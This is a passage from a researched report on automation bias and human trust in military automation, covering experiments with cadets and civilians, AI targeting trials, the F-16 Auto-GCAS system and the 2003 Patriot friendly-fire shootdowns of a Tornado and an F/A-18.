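Effort is another possible explanation. The cadets were responding to a request from their own course director about a task close to their future profession, while the civilians were answering a survey. The civilians' practice scores suggest that many either had not learned the task or were not trying hard. Someone who clicks carelessly will sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one. If the AI had given the same wrong answer, the researchers would count the switch as automation bias.

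The cadets were also surveyed three years later than the civilians, in 2025 rather than 2022, and by then chatbots had given far more people direct experience of AI making mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is sound, but it concerns how people identify the aircraft, not how they judge the advice. The groups also differed in that 72 percent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries.

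Participants in the experiment could not make errors of omission, such as missing an aircraft that the system never flags, because they could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Each cadet also worked alone, without a crewmate who had already accepted the machine's answer or a commander waiting for a decision, and nobody would die if the decision was wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that an armed force could write procedures telling its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Operators who obeyed would pass on the machine's errors whatever they privately thought of its advice.

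The results also do not show how cadets will behave after ten years of service. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Findings from other professions on the effect of experience are inconsistent. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, whereas experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

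### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from the sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

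The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to be overconfident, and people who know a lot to have learned its limits. Psychologists call overconfidence among beginners the Dunning-Kruger effect. The results roughly fit this pattern. Respondents with the least background in AI had a 20 percent probability of switching their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 25 percent for those with more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Across levels of familiarity with AI from the news, friends or work, the probability rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 percent, before falling to 22 percent.

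Switching measures reliance, though, and only some of it is automation bias. A respondent who switched from a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as one who switched from right to wrong. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored both good and bad advice.

One comparison in the appendix separates good switches from bad ones, covering only cases in which the advice contradicted the respondent's first answer and the respondent changed it. Among people who had done poorly during practice, about half of these changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people judge when to follow advice, but it is still a correlation. People who know about AI may also be better at recognising shapes or more careful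 with surveys.

Less skilled respondents switched more often. Those who got every practice aircraft right later switched about 18 percent of the time, and those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time when the adviser was an AI. Respondents also switched more in the harder trials. Both patterns are reasonable, since a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

The description of the adviser affected the public differently from the cadets. Members of the public switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect an unfinished algorithm to be better than an analyst who is still learning. A reviewer who made that assumption could put too much trust in an early version of a targeting program.

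Horowitz and Kahn defended the use of civilians partly by arguing that nothing suggested the public would perform this task differently from military personnel. The West Point results weaken that defence, because cadets were much better than civilians at identifying the aircraft and much less likely to follow wrong advice. Experiments on civilians may therefore exaggerate automation bias in the armed forces.

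### Simulated decisions to kill

Civilians deferred to the machine much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They were first shown images of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. They then saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, one at a time for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and finally the participant chose whether to fire a missile.

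The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In fact, it could not process the pictures, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
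| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. Military decision aids usually look more like the text box, so their designers can't rely on a plain interface to keep users sceptical.

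These figures are not directly comparable with the cadets' 3.9 or 8.3 percent, so they don't show that soldiers are ten times as resistant as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, including those in which the robot was right. The nearest equivalent is the rough estimate for trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, which is 10 percent for the cadets and 25 to 35 percent for the civilians who did the aircraft task.

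Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. In the easier aircraft trials, the picture contained enough information to show that the advice was wrong. In the drone task, participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. Holbrook and colleagues tested the pictures in advance so that people would feel unsure, and average confidence before the advice was about 55 out of 100. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is unsure and believes a robot sees better has a reason to defer to it, although here the belief was false.

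Participants still gave some weight to their own judgment. The students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In both experiments, participants were also less likely to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to resemble real military target identification, and they recommend testing people with military or police experience. The experiments are still relevant to one condition of real oversight, in which reviewers have no evidence of their own to recheck. In that condition, a robot's guesses persuaded the reviewers most of the time.

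### When there is no right answer to check

AI can influence cadets too, at least in decisions that depend on values. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

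The cadets also felt less responsible for the outcome when they worked with either AI. People who feel less responsible may put less effort into checking a machine's advice, although the experiment did not establish that link. The experiment also does not show how well cadets catch errors, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a difficult attack is justified. It does suggest that designers could make operators more or less willing to attack by changing how aggressive the system's recommendations are, even if the operators formally make every decision.

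In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether a machine could understand morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None mentioned following the robot's advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. These self-reports need not contradict the findings of Salatino and colleagues, because people can give reasons for a choice without knowing how much the advice affected it, which also makes written explanations weak evidence that a reviewer is independent.

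### The US Air Force's battle-management trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on problems closer to real operations in a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build tools that propose plans for tasks such as hitting a target or moving aircraft from a damaged base, and military crews try them out. Reports on the trials mainly cover the machine's errors, not how often people accepted them.

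In the second experiment, in summer 2025, the tools matched weapons and aircraft to targets. A general involved in the trials told The War Zone that an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Some of the algorithm's options would not have worked, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud. The general concluded that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

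The volume of solutions could make them difficult to check. According to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with error rates "on par with human error". A reviewer who spent five seconds on each solution would need more than eight hours to review one company's output. A crew would look at only a handful, and the software or the crew would have to choose which ones.

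The third experiment took place in autumn 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. People took around 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90 percent faster.

The comparison somewhat favours the machine. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of background, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 percent figure had also reworked all the briefing data into a form its software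 could process. Its tool was the best of several, and Ohlund said none was ready for operational use.

Even so, if the best tools keep this advantage, a crew whose own plans fail half the time will be poorly placed to correct a tool whose plans fail 3 percent of the time, and would often do better to accept the tool's plans. The crew would also see about 32 good plans for every bad one, whereas the West Point cadets received wrong advice half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' results may therefore overstate how well they would catch the errors of a system that is almost always right.

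Trust did grow during the third experiment. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She treated them as starting points, which is a good habit if users can see what still needs work. Henley does not report how many unworkable plans operators accepted or how many good ones they rejected. The Air Force evaluated the plans, so it could calculate both numbers if it also recorded which plans operators chose. Henley's (2026) report on the latest sprint in September again emphasised how much AI could speed up the process.

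## How do pilots come to accept automation that can take the controls?

A two-week trial cannot show how trust develops over years of use, but the US Air Force has flown the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in its F-16 fighters since September 2014. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the software takes the controls, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot.

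The automatic ground collision avoidance system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or a blackout in a hard turn. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

### When the software takes over

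Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain how the system works. The aircraft's navigation equipment fixes its position over a digital map of the terrain. The software projects the flight path, works out the profile of the ground ahead, and calculates whether an emergency recovery would still clear it. When there is almost no room left to recover, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

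The hard part was making the software act late enough that pilots would not regard it as a nuisance, but early enough to keep them from dying. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept a hard recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. An aircraft flying at 600 knots covers about 460 metres in that time.

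This limit ruled out relying on a warning. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery, so a warning early enough to help would come too early for pilots to tolerate. Older ground-warning systems had this problem, and some pilots turned them off. Those systems also couldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off in flight (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Defence Blog reports that it also has an override, so the pilot is on the loop. But a pilot with less than two seconds, who may be unconscious, can hardly review a particular recovery. The main protection against a wrong recovery comes from the people who designed and tested the software. They ranked "do no harm" first, "do not impede" the mission second, and avoiding a collision third. If they had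 put avoiding collisions first, the software would presumably pull up sooner and more often, and more pilots would switch it off.

### From resistance to trust

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US Air Force slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to automation that can take the controls. Pilots feared above all that the system would interfere with a mission, for example by making the aircraft climb while they were flying low to attack a target.

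In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014), Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown the system before it entered service. The pilots marked on a graph how capable they thought the system was and how much they trusted it, both at first and after gaining experience. Among the 11 who completed the graph, trust tended to start well below perceived capability and end just below it.

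Koltai and colleagues interpret this as calibration. But the pilots rated both their own trust and the system's capability, so the graph shows only that they believed their trust had come to match what the system could do. They had also helped to develop or test the system, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them more favourable towards it than other pilots.

When pilots were asked how much automation they would accept, 64 percent chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Lyons and colleagues analysed interviews with test pilots and found that trust came mainly from the system's ability to avoid false alarms. Its reliability in tests also helped, as did its use of a manoeuvre pilots already learn, levelling the wings and pulling up.

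*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results from interviews with ordinary F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study that began after the system entered service. The researchers judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots kept a "healthy skepticism", gained confidence from reports of lives saved, and tended to blame faults on hardware. Blaming hardware is sensible if it is at fault, but doing so would also preserve trust in faulty software.

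Pilots' attitudes may have changed quickly. In *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the NASA engineer Mark Skoog described a complete reversal within weeks. He had worked on the system for years and had reason to view it favorably, but the field interviews are consistent with his account.

Few pilots could have learned to trust the system from being rescued by it. In an online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12 percent had experienced an activation. The rest had to rely on what they knew about its design and on other people's stories.

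Some rescue stories are very persuasive. Fighter Sweep quotes an account of a student whose F-16 was diving at 55 degrees while his instructor repeatedly told him to recover. As the instructor called a third time, the software pulled the aircraft up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The episode, from loss of control to recovery, took less than 30 seconds. The Department of Defense describes a visit by a rescued pilot and his instructor to the squadron at Edwards Air Force Base that had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot from the squadron who died in 2001 when he flew into the ground in a jet that lacked the system.

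The official count of rescues has grown slowly. The Air Force slides, cleared for release in May 2017, listed four confirmed saves. Writing about the December 2020 final report of the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. It later put the total since September 2014 at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, but that figure is undated, so the total may now be higher.

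Stories can also mislead. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the crashed aircraft carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system. The test pilots said they would trust a new technology more if a fellow pilot presented it than if an engineer or manager did. That helps a good system win acceptance, but a respected pilot can spread a mistaken opinion just as easily.

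### Professional pride

Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak", in Koltai and colleagues' paraphrase. They thought that good pilots do not crash and so do not need the system. The test pilots were less harsh, and nearly all of them mentioned a colleague who had died this way. Yet a number of them said the system would help their colleagues without mentioning that it might save their own lives too. Fighter pilots need great confidence to do their job, but those who think only other people crash have little reason to leave the system on.

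Advocates promoted Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety, partly because combat systems were easier to fund. It also helped that the secretary of defense told the services in May 2003 to halve their accidents, and a later analysis found that fighter units could meet the goal only with Auto-GCAS. The Air Force installed the system without waiting for its pilots to trust it, and most of them probably relied on it before they had made up their minds about it.

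Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that pilots did not think activations harmed their reputations. Pilots might have resented an activation as a public judgment of their flying, since the software acts only when they have left a recovery very late. That late threshold may instead protect their reputations, because if the software intervenes mainly when a pilot has blacked out or become disoriented, the squadron can treat the event as something that could happen to anyone. Pilots may also have been unwilling to tell an interviewer that they worried about looking weak.

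Pilots may be less comfortable with equipment that monitors them directly. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, a 2026 study of 13 pilots, most with mainly military experience, found that opinions on cockpit monitoring and data collection differed greatly. Auto-GCAS compares an aircraft's path with a map without needing to assess the pilot's state of mind. But if a system assesses pilots by inferring disorientation from their eyes or heartbeat, they may reasonably ask who will see the record.

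Pilots who trust Auto-GCAS may take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said it would change how people fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. The test pilots disagreed about a display of two arrowheads, called chevrons, which move toward each other as a takeover approaches. The chevrons let pilots anticipate the takeover or pull up first, but they also show exactly how much closer to the ground a pilot can fly before the system takes over. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations.

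Pilots who fly lower because of the system also weaken the case for relying on it. AFRL's estimate that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes is based on past accidents, when pilots flew without it. If pilots begin to take risks that their predecessors avoided, the estimate becomes less reliable.

### AI dogfights and uncrewed wingmen

Auto-GCAS performs one manoeuvre for one purpose, but an AI that fights can go wrong in many more ways, and pilots have much less experience of it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, designed its Air Combat Evolution programme to increase trust in such systems by having people and machines dogfight together. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the best AI in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials beat an expert human pilot in 2020. An AI agent later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated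 adversaries.

These results show what the AI can do, but not how much pilots trust it, and published measurements of trust from the programme are hard to find. Attention is one possible measure. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines how pilots can divide their attention between monitoring an autopilot that manoeuvres the aircraft and doing other combat tasks. But a pilot who stops watching the autopilot may trust it or may be too busy to watch.

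Other work on the X-62A resembles Auto-GCAS more closely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The Air Force is also testing AI on six more F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base. According to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), a human pilot commands the takeoff and can override the software. A pilot in the cockpit can feel an odd manoeuvre immediately and take over.

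Accepting automation is harder for pilots when it flies a different aircraft from their own. The Air Force has ordered two types of uncrewed wingman, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. A fighter pilot will direct them with general orders while flying a jet, whereas crews of remotely piloted aircraft steer from the ground. In October, Trevithick (2026) reported in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* that an F-22 pilot had controlled one of the new drones, the FQ-44, from the cockpit for the first time in a test.

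Researchers described an autonomous drone wingman to 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots and asked what would most hinder their trust in it. Both groups worried about extra workload and the lack of a human decision maker in the drone. F-16 pilots also mentioned reliability, and F-22 pilots doubted that the drone could adapt to unexpected conditions. The pilots saw advantages too, such as sending the drone into danger instead of a person.

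The workload problem remains unsolved. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, who said on 1 December that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. Earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. If a pilot could spend half of every minute supervising them, each drone would get ten seconds of attention in a group of three and less than four seconds in a group of eight.

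Cropsey wants to make the pilot's decisions simple and "largely intuitive". A clear display would help, but it could also leave out the evidence a pilot needs to notice that a drone has chosen the wrong target. If so, the pilot would feel less burdened but supervise less well.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reported in 2024 that, in an experiment by Lyons's team, fighter pilots who worked with one unreliable drone did not lose trust in the reliable ones, though the unreliable drone increased their workload. Their trust is well calibrated if the fault is confined to that one drone, but if all the drones run the same software, a failure in one is a reason to trust the others less.

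Pilots who trusted the drones more also reported less workload. Trust may have reduced their workload, or an easier task may have made them more trusting. If trust does reduce workload, part of the reduction could come from pilots checking the drones less.

### Would a targeting aid earn trust in the same way?

Auto-GCAS had an unusual advantage in winning pilots over because its mistakes are hard to miss. A pilot notices an unnecessary recovery as soon as the aircraft pulls up, and if the system fails to act in time, the aircraft crashes and the crash is investigated. The system also deals with fixed, mapped terrain rather than an enemy trying to deceive it.

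A targeting aid's mistakes are harder to discover, because units at war seldom learn which outputs were wrong, and a strike may destroy the evidence. After months without a visible error, a unit could come to trust an aid that is often wrong. The unit's trust would grow with experience, as the F-16 pilots' did, but the unit would lack the feedback that made the pilots' experience informative.

Most F-16 pilots had never experienced an activation themselves, but they could still get feedback from their colleagues' flights because the Air Force had established what happened and told them. An armed force could do something similar for a targeting aid by investigating a sample of both approved and refused targets. This would be slower and less certain than examining a near crash, especially in territory the force does not control.

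Trusting Auto-GCAS is also less risky than trusting an automated wingman to choose targets. By the time Auto-GCAS acts, the plane would probably crash without it, so the pilot has little to lose by letting it fly, even if an unnecessary recovery might spoil an attack. An unnecessary strike can kill people, and the crew can often wait or look again before allowing one. F-16 pilots have learned, for good reason, to leave a machine alone in an emergency, but that would be a poor habit to bring to a wingman's choice of target.

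Simulators can provide some of the missing feedback. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises essential to building trust in the uncrewed wingmen. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used an F-16 simulator to study how the accuracy of a system's recommendations affects the trust of people directing these wingmen. Instructors can show the pilot afterwards which recommendations were wrong, but an enemy will look for errors that the instructors did not think to plant.

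## Why did Patriot crews defer to the system in 2003?

F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS partly because the Air Force told them what it had done on other pilots' flights. Patriot crews had a weaker basis for trust when they went to war in Iraq in March 2003. The Army had trained them to trust their system, largely because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a US Navy F/A-18.

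Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives the fullest account of why this happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, holds the Army more responsible than the crews.

### How a battery engages a target

When a Patriot battery's radar detects and follows an object, the operators see it on their screens as a track. Before anyone fires, the software or an operator has to establish whether the object is friendly, using its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF. The software also compares the object's flight path with those of known threats, including ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

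*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes the settings for identifying a track from those for firing at it.

| Setting | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track | Judges whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown |
| Automatic identification | Assigns the identity | Can question the result |
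| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies threats and ranks them | Must order each engagement |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

In semi-automatic engagement, an operator must approve each shot (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic engagement the system fires unless an operator intervenes (a human "on the loop"). An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Identification and engagement have separate settings, so an operator may have to approve every shot while relying on the software to identify every target.

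Operators have less control in automatic mode. Hawley calls this mode mostly "all-or-none" because it gives them few chances to influence how the software conducts an engagement.

### An automatic mode from the nuclear age

An engineer at the contractor told Hawley that the algorithms for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once someone authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer largely ran the battle. That much automation was reasonable at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when nearly everything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are easier to misread.

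Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army already wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies suggested that its algorithms were too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Under the first guidance, units were not to use automatic mode, but the Army still included it because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

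Automatic mode gained acceptance in the 1991 war, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and the Army came home "very full of itself". By April 1991, scientists were publicly disputing how many Scuds Patriot had hit, a question Hawley leaves aside. Even if Patriot had hit every Scud, that would have been weak evidence that its software could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

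In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation for a project at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence. He concluded in a paper that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode, but the people who developed the system and its training were not persuaded. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

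After the shootdowns, a warrant officer who had helped investigate them told Hawley that the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US name for the war). Hawley is the only source for this conversation, and he did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He also concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will happen but not when or how often. Still, the 2002 guidance supports his main point that the Army came to rely on a mode it had once told units to avoid.

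### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what followed. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and a symbol on its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men in the aircraft, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

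The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, several of which were unrelated to the crew's attitude to the machine. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and the cockpit did not display the fault. The ground crew had checked the IFF before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission.

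The battery could query two types of IFF code, one encrypted and one not. Its encrypted equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, although a Tornado with a failed power supply might not have answered either query.

The crew also had little information from other units. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for aircraft returning to the base, which suggested it was friendly. But the planners who wrote those procedures had not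 considered where the Patriot batteries were.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. This is the strongest evidence that a more sceptical crew could have prevented the deaths. But the crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. They had the authority to hold fire and some time to think, but little information beyond their own display. Their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms, so they also lacked the skill to recognise one.

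This crew probably did not show automation bias under the strict definition, which requires contrary evidence to be available. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

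### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any further shot. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. The software could still track threats, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference on 2 April caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare for a possible engagement. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight and destroys a target by hitting it. Since there was no ballistic missile,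 the seeker found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala, according to Fox News.

The commanders had added a human decision to the sequence, but the tactical director did not realise he was making it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He thought he still had time to decide and had not accepted the machine's advice to fire, so "deference" describes this mistake poorly.

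The official account differs from Hawley's in ways that affect what the operators could have noticed. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command's investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that both batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not say which ones. If the track on the screen was White's aircraft, its speed or path might have revealed the mistake. Hawley, who led the Army's later study of crew vigilance, believes the track came from interference, which would mean the operators had no aircraft to recognise. He explains the sequence in much more detail, but the public record does not show which account is correct.

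Investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence after launch to abort the missile, and recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for failing to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the board knew how the flight ended and could see which signs mattered, while the director had to pick them out in seconds. White's father, an Air Force veteran who had flown in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

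### Which mode, and eleven of what?

Published accounts contradict each other about which mode Patriot was in during the Tornado case. Breaking Defense states that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, firing on threats unless a person overrode them. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

The British summary does not name the mode, but it supports the view that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, because it describes the crew launching the missile and considers what would have happened if they had delayed firing. If Hawley is right that the F/A-18 batteries were in automatic mode, the Tornado is the only shootdown that Kahn and colleagues' statement could apply to.

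Some of the confusion may come from the word "autonomous". The British summary uses it to mean that the battery was working without its normal link to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) turned this into "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily mistake for automatic firing. A battery may also have been in automatic mode for one threat and semi-automatic mode for another on the same night. Hawley's phrase "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" suggests that software could fire by itself at a ballistic missile, while a crew still had to approve a shot at anything else.

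Sources also differ on what the number 11 counts. Hawley writes that two of 11 ballistic-missile engagements were friendly fire, and Breaking Defense that two of 11 launches hit allied aircraft. The best official figures, from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, are nine engagements of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft. Eleven is therefore the total number of engagements, not the number against ballistic missiles. It is probably not the number of launches either, since crews often fire more than one missile at a target, and one briefing to the board covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15".

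The corrected count shows that Patriot crews fired only once during the war at a target classified as an anti-radiation missile. The classification was wrong, and the target was the Tornado.

### Trained to trust

Others besides Hawley have blamed the crews' training. The British board found that Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and it listed both training and firing doctrine as contributory factors. The Defense Science Board reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

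Operators pass a rote drill by carrying out the right steps in the right order. Hawley explains that training mainly served to certify crews to join their unit's rotation, and that completing the drills became the measure of readiness. A crew could pass without having to decide that the software was wrong. Hawley describes such operators as brittle in the same sense as the algorithms, because they cope with familiar situations and fail in strange ones. If both are brittle, the crew is least useful in the unfamiliar situations where the Army needs it to correct the software.

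He also blames the command climate, in which it was widely believed that the system was more reliable than it was. His evidence is long acquaintance with the units, not a survey of crews, so it is hard to tell how many operators privately had doubts. Those who did might have fired anyway, because the Army had taught them to fire quickly. But unlike Navy pilots during a catapult launch, Patriot operators were also supposed to catch the machine's errors.

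Crews also had to stay alert for long periods in which nothing happened. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley took this to be about the shootdowns, which had not surprised him. Operators who monitor a machine gradually lose track of the wider situation, and have to work out what is happening before they can judge whether to intervene. A minute may be enough to decide, but only if they already know which aircraft are due to return.

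### Faulty information

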